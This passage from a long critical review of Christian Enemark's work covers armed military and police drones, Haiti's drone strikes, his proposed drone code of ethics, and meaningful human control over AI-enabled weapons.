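However, the operator's feelings do not settle whether the strike was wrong. Men carrying explosives through a war zone are ordinary military targets, and Bryant may be right or wrong to feel guilty. Enemark calls moral injury an injustice to the operator, which fits some cases better than others. A government that orders an unjust killing wrongs the operator as well as the victim, and the remedy is to stop ordering such killings. If the killing was justified, the operator's guilt is a misfortune. The government should help, as it would with any other injury at work, but it has not obviously done the operator an injustice.

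### What the state owes its operators

Enemark argues that a government that has spared its operators the risk of dying should also attend to the harm they may suffer from killing. At Creech, operators reportedly have to contact a psychologist every time they fire a weapon. He worries that this approach treats guilt as an illness, so that commanders can dismiss an operator's moral objection as a symptom. American and British drone units also have chaplains, but he expects religious guidance to help fewer people as societies become more secular.

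Enemark would rather let operators refuse, and he adopts the political theorist Janina Dill's proposal for a right of conscientious objection "on a strike-by-strike basis". The idea has some precedent. Members of British Reaper crews have reportedly refused to fire when civilians might die, and an American Reaper pilot supporting ground troops must "consent to release" a weapon even after the commander on the ground has cleared the strike. Enemark wants armed forces to formalise this discretion and honour a refusal as an act of moral courage.

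Enemark does not want to eliminate the risk of moral injury, because operators who fear it may be more restrained in using force, which protects people on the ground. This rules out some easy ways of making operators feel better. A former American airman recalled that crews called children "terrorists in training" to make them seem less human. If that worked, it would protect the crews' peace of mind but put the children at greater risk.

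An operator's right to refuse a strike is harder to defend when soldiers are under fire and could die if the operator refuses. Enemark's argument mainly concerns strikes where nobody needs immediate protection and the operator has time to think. Even then, as the al-Awlaki case shows, a commander can assign the strike to someone else. The right to refuse protects the operator's conscience, but it protects the target only if enough operators refuse or if a refusal makes commanders reconsider.

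### A gunman in a city

Police work under stricter rules, since they are supposed to protect everyone's life, including the suspect's. In *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing*, Enemark (2021) asked whether a "tele-present" officer, who acts at a scene through a drone, could follow those rules. He used the principles of necessity, proportionality and precaution from international guidelines on police use of force.

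Suppose a man alone in a tall building is shooting at a crowd below, and the police send up a drone with a gun. Enemark takes three conditions for necessity from the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns: no gentler method would work, the police use no more force than they need, and they must act within "seconds, not hours". The last condition is met because the man is still shooting. An officer could warn him through the drone's loudspeaker, unless each warning would give him time to kill someone else.

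Judging proportionality means comparing the harm the police expect to cause with the threat they want to stop. Only a threat to life can justify lethal force, and the gunman poses one. The police must also consider bystanders. A bullet fired from directly overhead may be less likely to pass through the gunman and hit someone else than one fired from the side, though it could ricochet off a hard floor. If nobody is near him, Enemark thinks using the drone would probably be both necessary and proportionate.

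The principle of precaution applies before anyone fires. Police should train officers, have medical help ready and bring a range of weapons, so that their plan does not commit them to killing. Sending a drone alone fits this principle poorly because its operator cannot push someone back, hold an arm, put on handcuffs or accept a surrender on the spot.

The nearest American precedent is from July 2016, when Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill Micah Johnson, who had shot and killed five officers. Oliver Davis, in *Theorizing the advent of weaponized drones as techniques of domestic paramilitary policing*, calls this the first known use of a killer drone by police in the United States. The robot did not fly, so it was not a drone by Enemark's definition, but his principles apply to it equally.

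An officer facing the gunman could also shoot in self-defence, but the tele-present officer can justify killing only to protect others. This makes little difference when a crowd is under fire, but it would matter a great deal if the police had stopped a man alone in his car. Officers who feared for their lives have shot people reaching for a phone. A tele-present officer is in no danger and can wait to see what is in the man's hand.

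Enemark cites evidence from Northern Ireland that safer officers use less force. Police there used force far less often after they received body-length shields and fireproof overalls. The comparison with drones is imperfect. A drone also takes away the officer's fear, but the police in Northern Ireland were still on the street, where they could talk to people and arrest them, which an officer operating a drone can't do.

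Being safe also gives an officer time to think only when nobody else is in danger. While the gunman is shooting, someone in the crowd may die as the officer studies the screen. The officer then has to judge the scene quickly from the camera alone, which may not show what a person there would notice, such as a suspect's demeanour. In a hostage siege, an officer at the scene can negotiate. An officer near a suspected suicide bomber can watch him closely and draw a gun at point-blank range, less conspicuously than a drone could approach. Enemark concludes that in both cases officers need to be present, and therefore at risk.

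In *Graham v. Connor* the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess police force from the perspective of a reasonable officer "on the scene". On a strict reading, an officer who fired by remote control could not use that standard as a defence. A court could read the phrase less literally, but it would still have to decide how much an officer should know before firing at someone seen through a camera.

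Distance may also change how officers see their work. *'Drones for good'*, a qualitative study of the Dutch national police drone team, found that team members felt removed from "real" operations and from the core purpose of serving and protecting people, but remained strongly committed to their profession's values. The study is relevant to Enemark's worry that remoteness makes police less sensitive to the public, but it does not show whether remote officers are worse at judging threats.

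Enemark is most doubtful about using drones against crowds, a use for which manufacturers saw a market. In 2014 the South African company Desert Wolf began selling a drone that fires pepper balls from four paintball barrels, and the police in Lucknow, in northern India, reportedly bought five. People under such a drone might panic and stampede, or become angrier because they cannot reach the officers shooting at them.

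The best reply to Enemark is that police do not have to choose between a drone and an officer. Officers behind cover could negotiate while a drone watched from above, with its weapon in reserve. Drones can also be used more gently than he supposed. *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (*Officer.com*, June 2026) describes a tactical operation in which Sacramento County sheriff's deputies disarmed a man this way. His objection that police lose options by using a drone therefore applies mainly when they send the drone alone. The concern remains that police may use force more often once it is safe and cheap for them.

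### Police drones in Haiti

When Enemark wrote in 2021, he knew of no police force that had used an armed drone violently. By 2026 police in Haiti had done so on a large scale. The government had set up a task force of police units and private contractors which, according to The Republic, worked outside the oversight of the national police. Its members flew small quadcopters carrying explosives against the gangs that control most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Hürriyet Daily News' *Civilians killed by Haiti gov’t drone strikes* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 operations between March 2025 and January 2026, including 17 children and at least 43 adults who apparently did not belong to criminal groups.

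Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes the organisation's conclusion that at least some of the strikes appeared to be "deliberate extrajudicial killings". One of the drones also killed two police officers when it blew up by accident at a police base in August 2025, according to Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes including 60 civilians* (2026).

If these quadcopters explode with their charges, they are one-way weapons and fall outside Enemark's definition of an armed drone. His principles of policing still apply to them. An average of almost nine deaths per operation is hard to reconcile with a rule that police may kill only to stop an immediate threat to life. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called the use of lethal force against the gangs unnecessary and disproportionate. The Haitian government could argue that it is at war, since the gangs are heavily armed and hold territory.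 It would then have to show that the fighting amounts to armed conflict, and the rules of war would still forbid it to target residents who are not fighting.

In the United States, the debate over armed police drones is still about how to prevent them. In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) warned that governments have "precious little time" to regulate them. By 2016, North Dakota had allowed police drones to carry "non-lethal" weapons, while several other states had banned all weapons on drones. The International Association of Chiefs of Police opposes arming police drones, largely because it doubts that the public would accept it. Enemark thinks this is a weak basis for the policy, because the chiefs would have no reason to keep it if public opinion changed.

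### From responsible use to a code

In October 2016, 53 countries signed an American-led declaration on the export and use of armed drones. They agreed that states should use the drones responsibly and promised to "continue discussions" about what that meant. Enemark writes in *A Code of Ethics for Drone Users* that governments have made almost no progress on the question since. Campaigners feared that any standards that emerged would be weaker than existing law.

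Enemark approached the question through prospective responsibility, a term in the title of his 2020 article. Prospective responsibility is a duty someone has before anything happens, as a lifeguard is responsible for swimmers who are not yet in trouble. Retrospective responsibility is blame for what someone has already done. Under Enemark's approach, a government would decide in advance when it may use drones, who may refuse to fire and what it will disclose. This suits drone strikes because secrecy and distance often make it hard to establish blame afterwards.

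Enemark's *Towards an Armed Drone Code of Ethics* (2023) turns this into eight principles. Later that year, in *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones*, Enemark selected five of them for armed forces.

| Principle | What it asks | Applies to | Among the military five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Classification | Use armed drones only in armed conflict or for law enforcement | All uses | No |
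| Human Agency | Keep the selection and engagement of targets under meaningful human control | All uses | Yes |
| Operator Discretion | Let an operator reasonably refuse to take part in an authorised strike | All uses | Yes |
| Urgent Other-Defence | Use armed drones only to protect people in immediate danger of death or serious injury | All uses | Yes |
| High Transparency | Disclose where, why and how the state uses armed drones, and the effects, as far as security allows | All uses | Yes |
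| Combined Arms | Use armed drones only alongside ground troops, crewed ships or crewed aircraft | War | Yes |
| Equal Assessor | Use an armed drone only if its operator can assess a threat as well as an armed officer at the scene | Law enforcement | No |
| Graduated Response | Use a lethal weapon only against a serious threat, when gentler measures have failed or would fail | Law enforcement | No |

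The military list omits the two police principles, as expected, but also Binary Classification, which would confine armed drones to conflict zones and to law enforcement at home. The second omission matters because armed forces, as well as the CIA, have killed people far from any battlefield. However, Binary Classification includes no rule for who decides whether there is an armed conflict.

Urgent Other-Defence would do more to stop such strikes. In war, it allows a drone crew to defend soldiers or civilians who are under attack. It forbids killing someone on the grounds that he may become dangerous at some unspecified time, so it rejects the Obama administration's broad idea of imminence. In law enforcement, it forbids using a drone to execute anyone, even someone a court has convicted. The code therefore excludes the "drone court" that Enemark had thought worth trying in 2021. The military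 version uses the slightly looser term "serious harm" instead of death or serious injury.

Enemark supports this principle by noting that many operators prefer protective missions and take pride in them. He also argues that someone who is not about to harm anybody is harder to describe as a threat. The second reason is persuasive for suspects far from a war, but less so for enemy soldiers in a conventional one. Soldiers are normally allowed to attack a column of tanks that will not reach the front for a week. Under the code they could not use a drone to do it, but they could send a crewed aircraft to drop the same bomb, which would put a pilot in more danger without making the people below any safer.

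Combined Arms responds to Enemark's worry that safety makes war easier to start. But a government could easily meet the requirement by sending crewed aircraft into airspace where nobody can shoot them down.

The police principles are stricter than his 2021 article. The commentary on Equal Assessor would limit armed police drones to rare cases where it is physically impossible to put an officer at the scene. If a police marksman could get into position opposite the gunman in the tall building, the code would forbid the drone that Enemark had earlier thought justified. Under the commentary on Graduated Response, officers deployed to the scene should try to stop the threat first. Both conditions can hold only if officers can get near the gunman but cannot reach him, so very few cases would qualify.

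### What a voluntary code can do

The code would not be legally binding. Enemark sees advantages in this, because a code is quicker to produce than a treaty and individuals can adopt it without waiting for their governments. A short text is also easier to remember, and legislators can later turn parts of it into law. He wants commanders to discuss the code with their crews, and he wants states to write it, or an amended version, into national policy.

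There appears to be no public record of a government adopting the code. Some practices, such as the reported freedom of British crews to refuse a strike, resemble parts of it, but they are older than the code and so do not show its influence.

Governments can easily abandon voluntary commitments, as the Trump administration did when it stopped publishing estimates of drone deaths. Haiti is a harder problem, because a government that disregards binding human rights law is unlikely to follow a voluntary code. The code is more likely to help where officials want to act responsibly but disagree about what that requires. Critics can also use it to ask specific questions of the states that signed the 2016 declaration, such as whether their operators may refuse to fire.

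## Weapons that use AI: judgment, control and responsibility

Enemark's code would keep selecting and engaging targets under meaningful human control. This principle belongs to the last of his four concepts, violence devolved to artificial intelligence (AI).

### Why Enemark speaks of devolution

Most of the debate is about "autonomous weapons", and governments disagree about what those are. Since 2012 the US government has used the term for a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross defines it similarly. The British government reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", so it could promise not to develop autonomous weapons and still build ones that the US government would call autonomous.

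In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, evidence sent to a House of Lords committee in March 2023, Enemark urged Britain to move towards the American definition. He labels that definition inconsistently, calling it broad in this evidence and narrow in his 2023 book, although in both places he means that it covers more weapons.

Enemark prefers to speak of devolution, as in British politics, where London has handed health and policing to Edinburgh but kept defence. The US Air Force divides a strike into six steps, each of which people can hand to AI separately: "find" (pick out a target in surveillance data), "fix" (obtain its coordinates), "track" (follow it), "target" (choose a suitable weapon and weigh the target's value), "engage" (use the weapon) and "assess" (check the effects). AI might find and track vehicles while people do the rest, or it might do everything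 unless a person objects. Either system might count as "semi-autonomous", and Enemark complains that the term leaves unclear which steps are done by AI and which by people.

Enemark is most concerned with the use of AI in critical functions, chiefly selecting and engaging targets. He sees no serious ethical problem if AI lands the aircraft. He is less sure about intelligence analysis, since software that picks out suspects in drone video influences who is killed even if a person fires the missile. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to automate that kind of analysis, and Google pulled out the next year after its employees objected.

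Armed forces have practical reasons to hand more functions to AI. Drone crews are hard to recruit and keep, computers react faster than people, enemies can disrupt a drone's link to its operator, and the cameras collect more video than analysts can watch.

### Could AI fight more ethically than people?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could commit fewer atrocities than human soldiers, because fear, anger and the desire for revenge drive many atrocities and a machine feels none of them. If machines would kill fewer civilians, states seem to have a duty to develop them. Enemark finds this argument intuitively appealing, and in two of his replies he accepts that outcomes matter.

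Enemark fears that AI could make attack and defence too fast for anyone to follow, so that conflicts escalate before people can stop them. There might then be more violence overall, even if each incident harmed fewer innocent people. The worry is serious but no easier to confirm than Arkin's prediction, and Enemark himself says that claims about future outcomes are hard to substantiate. It also concerns speed more than autonomy, since fast weapons could cause escalation even with a human supervisor.

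Enemark's other reply is that Arkin's side judges machines against human failure. If soldiers came to behave worse, machines could get worse too and still count as an improvement. This is true, but it gives no reason to prefer the soldiers. Enemark should instead emphasize that replacing people is only one way to reduce injustice. Soldiers who used AI to check their own decisions might act more justly than either soldiers or machines alone.

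### Judgment and the AI of 2026

Enemark's deeper objection is that AI cannot make moral judgments. Software may recognise a rifle's shape, but discrimination requires judging who is carrying it and why. Proportionality requires weighing human lives against a military objective, though they have no common unit. He thinks AI can only compute, while people do this weighing by drawing on what they have learned and lived through.

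This objection fits the AI he had in mind better than the AI of 2026. He assumed "narrow" AI, which performs one specific function, and called general, human-level AI "highly speculative". General-purpose models can now interpret images, speech, maps and written reports together and explain their interpretations. Given a picture of a man with a rifle beside a field, such a model can take into account both the possibility that he is guarding sheep and a report from an hour ago that describes him loading mortar shells. Who he is and what he is doing are questions of fact, and AI can draw inferences about them.

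Those inferences may still be wrong. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over Project Maven, gave evidence alongside Enemark in June 2023 (UK Parliament, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She pointed out that there is little combat data from which to build such systems, and said that a weapon in the field cannot determine the military value of an attack, because that depends on a wider strategy known only to the commander. Both are good reasons for caution, but neither is permanent, since a commander could give an AI system the plan, and armed forces could collect more data and run more tests.

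Lord Houghton, a former head of the British armed forces, suggested at the hearing that they proceed cautiously until someone had proved that machines could apply the two principles. Enemark answered that nobody could prove this because it was impossible, and he called the idea of a machine applying them by itself "philosophical nonsense, arguably".

In the book he supports this by suggesting that moral properties do not reduce to physical ones, so a machine that senses only physical things misses what matters morally. But people's eyes and ears also detect only physical things. Most philosophers who share his view accept that two situations with all the same facts must also be morally alike. If so, a system that got the facts right might learn to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, even without understanding why killing is wrong.

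Enemark can still say that such a system would not be a moral agent, someone who understands moral reasons and can answer for acting on them. That may be right, but it does not make a civilian whom the system correctly spares any less safe. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) shares Enemark's view that ethical conduct in war is more than technical compliance, but also warns that restraint can be "ethically costly" when leaders accept avoidable harm for the sake of moral safety. If a machine would kill fewer innocent people, those who refuse to use it owe the additional victims an explanation.

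Agency matters more when the rules are bad. Enemark notes that soldiers have sometimes disobeyed orders or betrayed a leader for a greater good, and he cites a history of the plot to kill Hitler. Soldiers have also shown mercy to enemies whom the rules allowed them to kill, and he thinks AI can do neither of these things.

General-purpose models already refuse some instructions because their developers trained them to. This is a weaker safeguard than a soldier's conscience, because the model risks nothing by refusing and a government that wanted an obedient weapon could train the refusals away. Most people also wouldn't want a weapon that disobeyed orders whenever its calculations favored a different action. Enemark's argument is strongest as a reason to keep people who can refuse orders between a government and its weapons.

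### Five signs of meaningful control

No government in the international talks has openly asked to remove people from the process altogether, so Enemark asks how much control people must keep. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2014. The phrase is meant to exclude nominal control, such as when a person approves whatever the computer recommends.

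In his evidence to the Lords, Enemark listed five signs that control is meaningful:

- People control the critical functions.
- They have time to understand what the AI is doing and override it.
- They do not trust it too much.
- It would be fair to blame them for any wrongdoing.
- The design of the system secures their control, so that nobody can give it away by flicking a switch.

Excessive trust in machines may be the hardest problem to fix. Operators of the Patriot air defence system have failed to override it when it misidentified friendly forces as enemies. Nolan told the peers that people are "extremely poor supervisors" of machines that are usually right, because the work is so boring. The week before, she had put a bug into her code by accepting a bad suggestion from ChatGPT.

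Better AI makes this problem worse. As a system makes fewer mistakes, its supervisor gets less practice at catching them, and a larger share of the supervisor's interventions will be wrong. At some point, a person who overrides the machine may be endangering civilians. Keeping a person in charge would then no longer save lives, so anyone who still wanted to do so would have to defend it on grounds of responsibility.

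### Green lights and red lights

Enemark distinguishes two ways for people and AI to share the critical functions. Under green-light control, AI may recommend a target, but the attack goes ahead only if a person approves it. Under red-light control, the attack goes ahead after a set time unless a person stops it.

Which one is acceptable depends on whether the target is a person or an object, what the attack is for, and how "cluttered" the setting is with civilians and friendly forces. The sea and the open sky usually have little clutter, while cities have a lot. The book applies these factors to armed drones in fifteen situations.

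| Target and setting | To attack | To protect the drone | To protect people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, little clutter | Red light | Red light | Red light |
| Object, much clutter | Green light | Red light, with more time to intervene | Red light |
| Person, little clutter | Green light | Green light | Red light, with more time to intervene |
| Person, much clutter | Never | Green light | Green light |
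| Person, law enforcement | Never | Never | Green light |

Most of this is sensible. A computer can track an incoming missile's path, and there may be no time for a human to approve shooting it down. It is harder to recognise whether a person is hostile, and a mistake about that is worse.

The middle column is odd because Enemark says that a drone has no morally valuable "self" to defend, yet he would let an operator use AI to help kill a person in a crowded place to save a drone. The scheme also fits badly with the code he published in the same year, which allows drone violence only to protect people in immediate danger. That code forbids everything in the first two columns, with or without AI.

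Red-light control also has a practical weakness, because it works only while the operator can communicate with the drone. Enemark therefore wants drones designed to stop the violence if the link fails. But armed forces want AI partly so that a drone can keep fighting when the enemy has jammed the link. Enemark's safeguard would prevent this, so an armed force that needed its drones to fight through jamming would be tempted to remove it.

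### The Harpy

The Israeli company IAI makes the Harpy, a weapon that flies over a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes. It cannot exceed a set flight time or leave a set area. Because the Harpy destroys itself, it falls outside Enemark's definition of an armed drone, and he calls it a flying mine.

The Harpy performs both critical functions itself, so it fails his first test. It also fails the test of timing, since it needs no link to an operator and nobody can be sure of calling it off. If a family stops beside the radar after launch, the Harpy will still attack the radar. Its design limits where and for how long it can operate, but those limits don't give anyone control over what it does within them.

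The other two signs are less clear. The Harpy's users may understand it perfectly and still have to trust that nobody is near the radar, because they cannot check. But its behaviour is simple enough to predict, so it would be fair to blame a commander who sent it over a busy town.

Nolan told the Lords that the Harpy does not really use AI. The committee's chair offered the anti-personnel mine as another example of a weapon that is autonomous without AI. If they are right, Enemark's example shows that a weapon can operate outside human control without sophisticated software. Enemark treats the lack of human control and the danger to bystanders as one problem, but more AI might reduce only the danger. A Harpy that could recognise people near the radar and break off its attack would spare some of them, although its users would have no more control than before.

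### Who is to blame?

The best-known version of the argument about responsibility is in Robert Sparrow's 2007 article "Killer Robots". He imagined an aircraft under AI control that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not foresee the system's choices and may have warned the buyers of this. The commander sent the aircraft into battle but did not choose this target. The machine chose it, but it cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

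Enemark shares the worry about a responsibility gap, in which injustices recur because nobody is held responsible for them. He adds that naming a culprit in advance does not close the gap. If a government declares one officer liable for whatever a system does, but that officer can neither understand the system nor intervene, the officer is a scapegoat. The real source of the wrong then remains unknown and uncorrected.

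Nolan saw this danger in draft articles on autonomous weapons that Britain co-sponsored in 2023. The articles would have commanders anticipate the damage from an attack even though the weapon might choose the exact time, place and target, a task she called impossible.

Others deny that the responsibility gap makes autonomous weapons wrong. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied to Sparrow in 2016 that the crucial question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, not whether there is always someone to blame. In *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus reviewed the arguments from responsibility, dignity and human agency. He concluded that some fail to show a moral difference between autonomous weapons and established ones, and that the present problem with autonomous weapons is their unpredictability.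 Enemark is also unpersuaded by the argument from dignity, because he thinks all violence degrades its victims.

These replies weaken Sparrow's conclusion. A commander who releases an unpredictable weapon near civilians is reckless and deserves blame for that, even if nobody could have foreseen which civilians would die. That leaves the cases in which everyone took proper care and the weapon still killed the wrong person. Ordinary missiles also malfunction, and few people think that makes every missile immoral. Enemark's demand for fairness still holds, because it rules out blaming an innocent person for such an accident. It also gives governments a reason not to use systems that nobody in the chain of command understands.

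The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots that sometimes err will need a functional equivalent of guilt, an internal state that prompts them to correct themselves. This could prevent further mistakes, but victims' families would still have no one to hold responsible for what happened.

### The Lords committee and the Geneva talks

Members of the Lords committee had clearly read Enemark's evidence. At the hearing, the chair began with his advice on definitions, and the Bishop of Coventry asked about his distinction between arguments from outcomes and arguments from agency. The committee reported in December 2023. Its summary, *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), called for a definition of autonomous weapons, human control at every stage and an international agreement that preserves "human moral agency". These recommendations match Enemark's views, but other witnesses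 also argued for human control, so the match does not show how much he influenced the report. The committee went against him on one point by proposing separate definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons, terms that he thinks obscure which functions people have given up.

In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the government committed to meaningful human control and said that fighting at sea might justify more autonomy than fighting in a city, much as Enemark had argued. But it refused to adopt a definition, because campaigners might use one as the starting point for a ban.

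That refusal suggests that Enemark only partly explained why the international talks have been slow. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and he blamed much of the delay on disputes over terminology. But some governments avoid a definition because they do not want the treaty that might follow.

In November 2026 the dispute was openly about a treaty. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reported that its review conference failed to launch negotiations after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from big arms producers, including the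 United States and Russia, had weakened the agreement and left open whether any future measures would be binding.

### Robots that look human

The 2023 book includes a sixth sign of meaningful control, missing from the Lords evidence: people should avoid treating AI as if it were human. Those who do may trust it too much or blame it for what its users did. Enemark saw a slight tendency to do this in the description of some prototype drones as "loyal wingmen".

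Enemark has since become more accepting of giving autonomous weapons human characteristics. *Anthropomorphic warbots and artificial humanity* (2025), a conference paper, notes that some military ethicists oppose this for fear that people will hold machines morally responsible. Enemark now considers a universal prohibition impractical and undesirable, because people habitually make sense of things by seeing them as human, and some resemblance might help soldiers trust the robots they work with. He proposes "responsible anthropomorphism", which would judge human-like robots differently depending on whether they assist soldiers, use force or are victims in war.

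Enemark is probably right that a ban on human-like designs would not stop the habit of humanizing machines, since soldiers have named even bomb-disposal robots that look like small tanks. But designers can still strengthen or weaken that habit, and he now counts as a possible benefit the same trust that worried him in 2023. A human face on a robot that carries stretchers might reassure the wounded, but on a robot that recommends targets it could make an officer slower to question a bad recommendation. That is a good reason for a narrower ban on human-like designs for robots that help decide whom to kill.

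Enemark is developing the idea in a book for Oxford University Press, *Anthropomorphic Robots and Ethical Human-Machine Warfare*. In late November 2026 the University of Southampton still listed it as a current project.
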